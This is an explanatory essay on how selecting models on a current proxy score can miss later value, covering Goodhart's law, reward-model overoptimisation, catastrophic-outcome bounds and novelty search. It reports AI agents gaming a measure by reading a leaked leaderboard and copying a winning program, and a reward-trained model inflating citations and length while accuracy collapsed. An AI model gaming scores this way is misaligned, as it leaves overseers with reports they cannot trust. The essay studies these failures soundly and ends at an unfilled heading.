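# Why selecting on current performance can miss the capabilities that matter later

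## What are a proxy objective and a selection pressure?

Engineers build a machine learning model by adjusting its weights, a large collection of numbers, until the model does well at some measurable task. During a long training run, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, test them, and keep only the good ones. They choose learning rates, datasets and training methods in much the same way. They base each choice on a score they can compute now, although the use that matters may be months away.

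Suppose a lab trains a language model and saves a hundred checkpoints. It runs each on the same mathematics test, keeps the top scorer and deletes the rest. Six months later, the lab wants a programming assistant and starts from the checkpoint it kept. The mathematics test did not measure how well each checkpoint could be trained to program, so one of the deleted checkpoints might have been a better starting point.

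The test score is a proxy objective, a measured quantity that training or selection raises and that stands in for what people want. The target is what the laboratory wants now, which is skill at mathematics in general and not only on these questions. Later value is how useful a candidate proves after further training, further search or a change of environment. Here, it is how good a programming assistant the checkpoint can become. Selection pressure is the degree to which a trait raises a candidate's chance of being kept or reinforced. If the marking program often misses an answer inside a long explanation, terse checkpoints score higher, which creates selection pressure towards terseness although nobody asked for it.

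### Selection at four levels

Selection acts first on the model's weights. A training program feeds the model a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is called gradient descent, and a single training run may repeat it more than a million times.

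While training adjusts a model's weights, developers choose among checkpoints and settings. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests language models on how-to procedures, gives scores for successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with one billion weights scored 0.06 after 20,000 training steps, 0.96 after 760,000, 1.51 after 1,140,000 and 1.49 after 1,530,000. It scored 1.59 at the end of its first training stage. Anyone using this test to choose between the checkpoints at 1,140,000 and 1,530,000 steps would have picked the earlier one, by a margin of 0.02.

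Developers also select whole training recipes, which set the stages a model goes through and their order. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model, which post-training then refines. Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded outputs or actions more likely.

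*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents an OLMo 2 replication in which each training stage starts from the end of the previous one. An intermediate stage called mid-training starts from the last pretraining checkpoint, which scored 1.59 on the how-to test. SFT comes next, followed by training on preference data and two rounds of RL. The how-to scores suggest how much the training recipe can matter. The model from the developers' own mid-training scored 6.39, four times the score at the end of pretraining, and the finished model scored 5.96. Choosing a different late pretraining checkpoint could not have produced a gain that large. A stage can also start from several checkpoints merged into one, and the training software behind *Olmo 3* (2025) includes tools for doing this.

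Even the choice of scoring rule affects which model a laboratory keeps for later work. Language models answer with some randomness, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@20 of 50%. A second model that has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@20 of about 88%. A laboratory would therefore keep the first model if it ranked them by pass@1, but the second if it used pass@20.

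Research communities also select, by copying methods that did well elsewhere. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports on image generators, released between April 2025 and April 2026, and found that all of them used the same sequence of pretraining, continued training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Eight name continued training as a separate stage, and two fold it into late pretraining. The survey concludes that a laboratory joining the frontier in 2026 no longer has to discover a recipe and only needs to execute the shared one well. The reports may agree because the recipe is the best available or because everyone copied what scored well early, and their agreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

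### Gradient descent and the Price equation

Whether gradient descent belongs on this list is debatable. *Optimisation*, an online essay, contrasts selected behaviour with behaviour guided by prediction, and counts gradient descent as selection. A commenter objects that natural selection needs a varied population from which some members are culled, while gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another commenter replies that gradient descent can be seen as choosing among all the possible small steps from the model's current position, based on the slope of the loss. The reply adds that natural selection and gradient descent both act locally, with little or no foresight.

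The objection matters in practice because a laboratory that picks among a hundred checkpoints can save the runners-up and return to them, whereas gradient descent carries one model forward and overwrites it at each step. But the reply identifies what matters for later value, which is that the gradient depends on the current loss on the current examples. A use of the model that the loss leaves out can influence the step only by accident.

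A piece of mathematics from biology makes the kinship more exact. Take a set of parents and their offspring, and let z be any trait one can put a number on. Let w be a parent's relative fitness: its share of the offspring generation divided by its share of the parent generation, so that w averages one. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in the average trait as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

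Here Cov is covariance, E is an average over parents, and Δz is the offspring's trait minus the parent's. The covariance term is selection, which raises the average if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term is transmission, which covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring. The equation follows from writing the offspring average as E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) plus E(wΔz). The first part is the covariance because w averages one, and the second is the transmission term.

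The equation applies directly to the laboratory. Suppose it has only four checkpoints, which would score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a programming test that nobody has run, and the one selected by mathematics score happens to be the one at 70. That checkpoint has a relative fitness of four, and the others have zero. The average programming score was 55, so selection contributes +15. If the next stage of training then lowers the survivor's programming score by 5 points, transmission contributes −5, and the average has risen by 10 points overall.

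Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and does not make forecasts. Van Veelen and colleagues, who are critics of the equation, compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation provides a general definition of selection, which no particular model can. The critics' point still applies here, because a covariance describes one round of selection, and a new round under new conditions has its own covariance.

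Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the Price equation to gradient descent. In the equation, selection equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. Frank lets the population shrink around its average until a single set of weights remains. The slope then becomes the gradient, and a step size or some other scaling replaces the variance. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, argues that ordinary stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an asexual population once one adds random noise of a particular form, tied to the mutation rate and to changes in the population's variance. The Adam optimiser also needs a change to its momentum term. The likeness between evolution and gradient descent depends on these conditions, but it is enough to justify using "selection" for both, as long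 as nobody infers that they behave alike in every respect.

The slope of fitness on a trait can be a misleading measure of selection pressure, because a trait can be associated with fitness without affecting it. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, analysed records of 3,808 superb fairy-wren nestlings from 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest, with a standardised slope of 0.108. But when the team used pedigrees to estimate the genetic association between weight and survival, it was −0.025, indistinguishable from zero. Weight and survival varied together within and between years, so environmental conditions probably affected both. Similarly, terse answers could be associated with high test scores only because both appear late in training.

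### A worked example

When the laboratory keeps the best scorers, the expected later value of what it keeps is the correlation between score and later value times the average score of the kept group. This holds if score and later value are measured in standard deviations from the pool's average and are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that the average later value at a given score lies on a straight line, whose slope is the correlation. Breeders have long relied on this formula. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, write it as the product of the selection intensity, the correlation between the index and what the breeder wants, and the standard deviation of the latter.

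Groen Kennisnet's *9.5 Selected proportion and selection intensity* defines selection intensity as the selected group's average score, in standard deviations above the population mean. For the top 1%, it is 2.665, according to the table in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*. If the correlation between score and later value is 0.3, the selected candidates' expected later value is 0.3 × 2.665, or 0.80 standard deviations above average. If the laboratory's needs change and the correlation becomes −0.2, the same candidates' expected later value is 0.53 standard deviations below average, which is worse than picking at random.

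| Share kept | Average score of those kept | Later value at correlation 0.3 | Later value at correlation −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | −0.53 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1.19 | −0.79 |

Even a correlation as low as 0.3 helps the laboratory considerably. Individual candidates vary widely around these averages, but at 0.3 a candidate from the top 1% still has above-average later value about four times in five. At −0.2, that falls to about three times in ten. Stricter selection makes the average gain or loss larger.

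The figures need two corrections in practice. First, they describe the top 1% of a very large pool, and the best of a small pool are less extreme on average. Walsh (2013) points out that the best from each of ten random groups of ten are, on average, less extreme than the best ten of the whole hundred. The best of exactly a hundred independent candidates is expected to lie about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which lowers the 0.80 to 0.75. Second, checkpoints from one run resemble their neighbours, so a hundred of them vary less than a hundred separate models.

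Joint normality is the larger assumption. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa checked whether their plant data followed bell curves before they used the formula, but test scores may not follow one, since they can't exceed 100%. If the relation between score and later value bends near the top, the straight line will predict later value poorly among the high scores from which the laboratory selects.

### Three ways for a good score to mislead

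A proxy can be an inaccurate measure of what it stands for. If the pretraining data included some of the test questions, the model's score overstates its current skill at mathematics, and repeating the test gives the same inflated score. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target, concerns this failure.

Noise is a separate problem. On a test of 500 independent questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank two checkpoints that are one point apart. Adding questions reduces this error. In the calculation above, if random error accounts for half the variance in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.21 and the expected later value falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Independent noise can eliminate a gain, but it can't make a positive correlation negative.

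A laboratory can choose the wrong checkpoint even with a perfect test of current mathematical ability, because the best model today may be a poor basis for what comes next. More or better mathematics questions won't help, because the laboratory needs evidence about later use.

A single correlation can combine all three without showing how much each contributes. Suppose that the measured score depends on later value only through a chain: measured score to true score, true score to target, target to later value. In the normal model, the correlations along the chain multiply. Links of 0.9, 0.67 and 0.5 give about 0.3 overall, and so do links of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.9. In the second case the test is noisy, and a perfectly precise one would double the overall correlation to 0.6. In the first case it would add only about 0.03, so the laboratory would do better to spend its money on another link.

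Breeders can correct for noise when they measure how well performance in one environment predicts performance in another. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* compares the same wheat lines in the environment where breeders select them and the one where farmers will grow them. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities (the share of variation in each environment that is genetic), so an observed correlation of 0.3 with heritabilities of one half becomes 0.6. A corrected correlation below one reflects a real change in ranking. In *Estimation of genetic parameters and genotype-by-environment interactions related to acute ammonia stress*, a study of shrimp at two salinities, the genetic correlations between the environments were only 0.38 and 0.39 for two measures of ammonia tolerance and 0.54 for growth, so many of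 the best families at one salinity would not have been the best at the other.

A trait selected for one function can also turn out to be useful for another, which Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba named exaptation in 1982. Feathers are an example, since they appear in fossils before the ancestors of birds could fly. Scientific American's *Evolution Is an Opportunist* reports a simulation by Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner that tried to measure how common such potentially useful traits are. They took a model of the 1,397 chemical reactions in the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* and swapped reactions at random 5,000 times, requiring only that the network could still live on glucose. Of the 500 networks they made this way, 96% could live on several fuels, and the average network could use almost five besides glucose. Networks with more reactions could use more additional fuels.

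The result comes from simulated chemistry, and the two had not yet confirmed it in living organisms. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a capability will be absent because nobody selected for it. Biologists dispute the term because they can seldom work out what a trait was selected for, and Greger Larson of Durham University holds that nothing was ever designed for its current use. Developers of a trained model, by contrast, chose the score themselves and can look it up.

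## When does optimising a proxy harder stop helping?

In the worked example above, keeping the top 0.01% of candidates always beat keeping the top 1%, provided the correlation was positive. That calculation assumed that the relationship between score and later value stays linear up to the highest scores. It often doesn't, even if the laboratory only cares about today's target. As the laboratory optimises a proxy harder, the score can keep rising while the target stalls or falls. This kind of breakdown is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975.

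### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, according to why the score and the target diverge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise their classification.

The regressional form arises whenever the score correlates imperfectly with the target. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In machine learning, the checkpoint that scores highest on a short test probably got part of its lead from lucky guesses, so it will tend to score lower on a fresh test, though still above average.

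In the extremal form, selection reaches candidates unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained pools of 48 small neural networks on biological tasks and ranked them by the size of their internal activations. On most tasks, networks with smaller activations lost less accuracy on new data. But on a task about variants of the enzyme amylase, the networks with the very smallest activations had collapsed. The median network that this ranking picked had 99.8% of its internal units dead and predicted almost the same value for every variant. Its average error was low because a constant guess is hard to beat on that task, but it was useless for telling good variants from bad.

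The causal form arises when a third factor raises both the score and the target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggest answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a scoring model may learn to favour length. Selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Weight and survival were similarly related in the fairy-wren nestlings.

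In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the measure. People sometimes do this with public leaderboards, and AI agents can do it too. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents write programs that find patterns in DNA. When a data leak exposed the study's leaderboard, two agents read it and submitted exact copies of an earlier winning program. Smith discarded all 36 runs from that period.

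One failure can combine several forms. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward based on the number of citations, legal jargon terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. The reward climbed steadily, while accuracy fell from 50% (chance) to 7.2%. Citations and jargon often accompany legal expertise without producing it, which is the causal form. The collapse in accuracy looks more like the extremal form. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that. Responses grew until the limit cut off the last line, where the answer belonged. The share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

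The model may not have become worse at law. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of space to give one.

### How much of a high score is error?

Suppose that a candidate's score is its target value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with mean zero and variance one. A candidate scores 4. The target value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the score, and the candidate's expected target value is 2. If the variances differ, the general formula is

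E(target | score) = score × V_target / (V_target + V_error)

where V stands for variance. If the error variance is three times the target variance, a score of 4 implies an expected target value of only 1.

In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected target value, so harder selection keeps helping, though by less than the scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a very weak version of the law. *Embedded Agency* says the regressional form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged when all scores are equally noisy, but can reverse it when some are noisier than others: a score of 4 with error variance 3 implies an expected target value of 1, while a score of 3 with error variance 1 implies 1.5.

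Now suppose that the test badly mismeasures one candidate in a hundred, whose error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| Score | Expected target, all errors alike | Expected target, one in a hundred mismeasured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 |

Up to a score of about 4, the mismeasured candidates hardly matter. At 6 they make up about 91% of candidates with that score, because ordinary candidates almost never score that high. Their scores are a very poor guide to their target values, so a laboratory that requires a 6 does much worse than one that accepts a 4.

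Far beyond the end of the table, the expected target value would slowly rise again, because even the wide errors follow a bell curve. If the errors instead had a power-law tail, where the probability of an extreme value falls only as a power of its size, the expected target value would keep falling. For a normally distributed target and an error whose density falls as 1/size^b, it approaches b divided by the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that score and target correlate negatively among the top scorers when the error's power-law tail is thicker than the target's.

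Heavy-tailed errors stop harder selection from helping when excellent candidates are much rarer than badly mismeasured ones. If the target and the error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument still applies and, on average, half of a high score comes from the target.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and checking it against people at every step would be expensive.

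Gao and colleagues avoided that expense with a synthetic setup, which later studies have copied. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for people, and proxy reward models learn from its judgements. The researchers optimise against a proxy and check the results with the gold model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with both reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged and picks whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest.

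The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence allows optimisation strength to be compared across methods by measuring how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that in the curves Gao and colleagues fitted, the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalls or falls. The bell-curve model explains the rise, because the best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and log n is close to the KL divergence when n is large. Independent normal error would only make the gains smaller, so the fall must have another cause, such as a heavy tail or the extremal form.

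The gold model limits what the experiment can show because it is also a learned model. If it shares a flaw with the proxy, both will give high scores to answers that exploit that flaw. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their scaling laws may no longer hold once models can.

Developers commonly penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point, but this can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives some answer once in a trillion attempts, and the reward model scores that answer 10,000 points too high. If training makes the model give it once in a hundred attempts, the average proxy reward rises by 100 points. The KL divergence is then only about 0.22, close to the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers, and the other 99% of answers are no better than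 before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) makes the general claim that regularising with KL divergence does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification. Capping the reward would prevent this particular failure.

How far it is worth optimising also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one for a simplified model in which answers have normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve the average reward by more than

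σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly: if p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million lifts the ceiling from about 5.2σ to 5.6σ. They tested the law's shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

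The proxy's own scores don't show when optimising it has stopped helping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test with up to 405 answers per prompt. The standard model scored its picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the standard model's picks lowest.

Testing the reward model's accuracy beforehand may not help either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge creative writing, then trained other models to write stories the judges rated highly. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model rated the writing model higher when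 it was trained with the non-reasoning judge. With a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writing model's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head contests, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. With the non-reasoning judge, it peaked at 961.

Part of the explanation may be that the stories changed during training, so accuracy on the fixed set measured the wrong thing. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of held-out story pairs. A follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

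### Selection without any training

Smith's DNA study suggests that optimising a proxy harder can stop helping even when it only means choosing among finished candidates, without a training loop that gives a model thousands of chances to learn what the proxy overrates. Smith collected programs written by a language model, each in a single run and without feedback from the test. One set of instructions produced 114 programs and another produced 83. He scored them on the small test he used for selection and on a larger held-out test with 53 datasets.

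The two scores rose together across most of the programs, but stopped doing so above about 0.87 on the selection test. In the first pool, the program with the highest selection score was pathological and did badly on the held-out test. Smith then simulated drawing N programs from a pool and keeping the one with the highest selection score, with 5,000 repetitions for each N. In the first pool, the winner's held-out score fell as N grew, because larger draws were more likely to include the pathological program. In the second pool, which had no such program, the winner's held-out score rose with N and levelled off.

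One bad program in 114 is close to the rate in the table above, and the simulation's results are much as we would expect from it. If one candidate in a hundred is mismeasured, a draw of ten contains at least one mismeasured candidate about 10% of the time, and a draw of 500 more than 99% of the time. The single-run program with the best held-out score, 0.876, had a selection score of only 0.802, so picking the program with the highest selection score would have missed it.

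Repeated optimisation also did harm. In one run where an agent kept revising its program against the selection test, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699. The result for selection alone comes from one task and one language model, and a single program accounts for the decline in the first pool. This result shows that the failure can happen without iteration, but gives little idea of how often it does.

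### A theorem about fixed proxy rewards

In these experiments, over-optimisation produced bad stories and useless programs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* when it would produce a catastrophe. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a proxy reward. The designer fixed this reward in advance, and it depends only on outcomes.

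They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best a policy can achieve on average without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is what the capable agent achieves if it maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. They argue this is far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two.

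The theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the agent's expected performance at or above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D(threshold ‖ unrelated-reward baseline)

Here a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with a chance of heads equal to the threshold and the other with a chance equal to the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation. The factor 1/a appears because most of the good outcomes a designer lists will be unattainable, so the list needs roughly 1/a entries.

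With a threshold of 0.5 and an adjusted baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 2.3 million of them, which a large company could collect. If a is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far greater, since describing one complete course of events might take terabytes. But D only gets that large if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, which is probably the most disputable part of the argument.

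The theorem also assumes that outcomes have independent rewards, so learning that one outcome is bad tells us nothing about a nearly identical one. Real reward models do generalise, although imperfectly. A second version of the theorem lets outcomes within a group share a reward, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can stay just as large if all the outcomes in a group are about equally attainable. Both versions assume that attainability is unrelated to value, which is questionable because people have arranged much of the world to make good outcomes easier to reach.

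The paper's other main result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Optimising some proxy to a limited degree will beat the harmless baseline, however little information the designer can supply, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The agent gains by leaning slightly towards policies that score higher on the proxy and otherwise staying close to the baseline. The law shows only that a suitable proxy and optimisation strength exist, so a designer can't use it to work out which proxy to choose or when to stop.

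### When is it safe to push a proxy?

According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. That condition is too strict to expect in practice, but optimising a proxy can still be harmless over the range that a developer actually uses. The bell-curve model is one such case, and Smith's second pool behaved like another. In both, large errors were no more common than large real differences, and nothing was trying to game the score.

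It is hard to know where that range ends. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate that point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. The law from Aouad and colleagues, under which the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, is a partial answer. But it applies to a model with normally distributed rewards, and a developer would still have to estimate p. It also doesn't protect against a rare answer that the reward model wildly overrates.

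Developers can instead look for the point where more optimisation stops helping by measuring the target separately at several optimisation strengths. Raychev and colleagues rated their writers every ten training steps, so they could see the ratings peak at 803 before falling to 501. A developer with the same ratings could have gone back to the peak if the weights from around that point were still available. This only works when someone can measure the target independently of the proxy, and a candidate's usefulness for work that nobody has started is much harder to measure.

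## Why can picking the current best discard the ancestors of later successes?

Even a perfect test of what a candidate can do now may not show what someone could build from it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer has to push their fingers further in, which at first looks like getting more stuck. Pushing inwards is a stepping stone, an intermediate form that leads to a later success, regardless of its own score. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

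*Selecting for Selection* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) uses a deceptive puzzle small enough to check by hand. A candidate is a string of 16 zeros and ones, split into eight pairs. Each pair earns 1 point if its digits match. Each block of four digits earns 2 points if its two pairs are identical, each half of the string earns 4 if its two blocks are identical, and the whole string earns 8 if its halves are identical. Only all zeros or all ones earns the maximum of 32.

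A string of eight zeros followed by eight ones scores 24, because only the last comparison fails. Changing the whole left half to ones would raise the score to 32, but changing only the first digit lowers it to 17, and no mixture of zeros and ones in the left half scores above 20. Once every member of a population scores 24, a search that keeps the higher scorer has almost no way to reach 32. Populations selected on score alone finished with an average of 22.

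### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley tested their idea on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four that worked as a compass towards the goal, and a small neural network turned these signals into movement. An evolutionary program called NEAT started from simple networks and added nodes and connections over the generations. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the goal when its time ran out. The score measured this distance accurately, but the maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal. A robot stuck in one of them outscored a robot that had gone partway along the longer route that led to the goal.

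Novelty search keeps the same program and changes only what it rewards. It records where each robot ends up and finds the k nearest end points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. The robot's novelty is its average distance from them:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, neighbour 1) + … + dist(x, neighbour k)]

The most novel robots reproduce, and any robot whose novelty exceeds a set threshold also enters the archive. The program checks whether a robot comes within five units of the goal only to determine when to stop. Once several robots have ended up in the same dead end, another that ends there gets a low novelty score, so robots that reach other places become the parents of the next generation.

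| Maze | Solved by selecting on distance to goal | Solved by novelty search | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average, while selecting on distance to the goal needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting on distance did no better than selecting at random. Random selection also removes the pressure to get closer to the goal, so removing that pressure can't by itself explain why novelty search succeeded.

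In another version of the experiment, Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour by its score alone, so a robot counted as novel if its distance from the goal was unusual. This version solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. It treated a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route as identical if they were equally far from the goal, so it often discarded robots whose descendants might have solved the maze.

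The pair also evolved two-legged robots. Those evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected on distance walked. A robot that begins to swing its legs rhythmically tends to fall over, so selecting on distance penalises the rhythm that walking needs.

Novelty search worked poorly in the runs with two outer walls removed, because a robot could wander into the empty area outside and end up somewhere new each time without learning to get past a wall. The problem was this lack of limits, not the amount of detail in the description of behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial in the enclosed maze, novelty search still solved it without a significant slowdown. They suggest adding a minimum requirement that candidates must meet, or using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary score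 to refine it. Selecting on distance also failed in the open maze, so novelty search's weakness there is not a reason to return to the score.

### The bacteria that were behind at generation 500

A designer chose the maze's dead ends, so the result might be weak evidence about searches that nobody designed. Bacteria are a better test because researchers can measure fitness by growing two strains together, the same competition that decides which strain survives.

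*Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* describes 12 populations of *E. coli* that share an ancestor and have adapted to the same laboratory conditions for more than 73,000 generations. Researchers freeze samples along the way so that they can revive them later. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived four clones from generation 500 of one population, two from the lineage that later took over and two from lineages that later died out. All four were between 13% and 23% fitter than the ancestor, but the clones from the successful lineage were 6.3% less fit than the other two. If that gap had stayed constant, the successful lineage would have gone extinct in about another 350 generations.

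To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, Woods and colleagues restarted evolution ten times from each of the four clones and let it run for 883 generations, about as long as the lineages had coexisted. After the first beneficial mutation had spread, the winners' descendants were still about 4.5% behind. By the end, they were 2.1% ahead on average, although some of the losers' descendants beat some of the winners'.

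The winners' advantage lay in which later mutations could help them, not in a faster mutation rate. In four sequenced descendants of each type, the team counted 16 new mutations among the winners and 15 among the losers. Both types carried a mutation in topA, a gene that affects how tightly the bacterium coils its DNA, but the two mutations changed different, neighbouring amino acids. A later mutation in spoT, which regulates many other genes, raises fitness by about 9% in the ancestor. It worked about as well alongside the winners' version of topA, but brought little or no benefit alongside the losers' version, even though that version had given the losers faster early progress.

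The topA mutation cannot be the whole explanation, because only 6 of the 20 winner populations in the replay evolved a spoT mutation (none of the 20 loser populations did). Woods and colleagues therefore expect that interactions with other genes also contributed.

An experimenter who kept only the fittest clone at generation 500 would have discarded the eventual winners. They survived in the flask because the population was large, and neither lineage could eliminate the other before both had acquired further mutations. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful new variants its evolvability. Developers of self-modifying coding agents distinguish an agent's own score from its metaproductivity, which is how good its descendants become.

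It is less clear how often a leading lineage has worse prospects. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) note in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* that, in several microbes, fitter strains tend to have less capacity to adapt further. That would help a trailing strain catch up, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the eventual winners overtook the leaders.

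### Fuels that nobody selected for

In the bacteria, selection on present fitness favoured a change that was harmful later. Selection can also leave later value to chance. Barve and Wagner simulated metabolic networks that were required only to live on glucose, yet most could live on several fuels. Because every network met the requirement, it could not distinguish those that could also use acetate, for example, from those that could use only glucose.

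Chemical similarity between fuels doesn't explain the result well. According to Scientific American, networks that could live on glucose couldn't reliably live on molecules easily made from glucose. Barve and Wagner also repeated the experiment requiring each of the other 49 fuels in turn, and most of the resulting networks could again use several fuels.

Barve and Wagner did not rank the networks, so reactions that did nothing for growth on glucose could accumulate. If they had kept only the fastest-growing network after each swap of reactions, fewer spare capacities might have survived. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about requiring a minimum level of performance than about picking the best performer.

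In *Q & A*, Palmer reports a suggestion that exaptations may outnumber adaptations several-fold. But the simulation counted abilities that could become useful, and these don't always bring a benefit. For example, being able to eat acetate doesn't help a bacterium that never encounters it.

### Learning rates chosen too early

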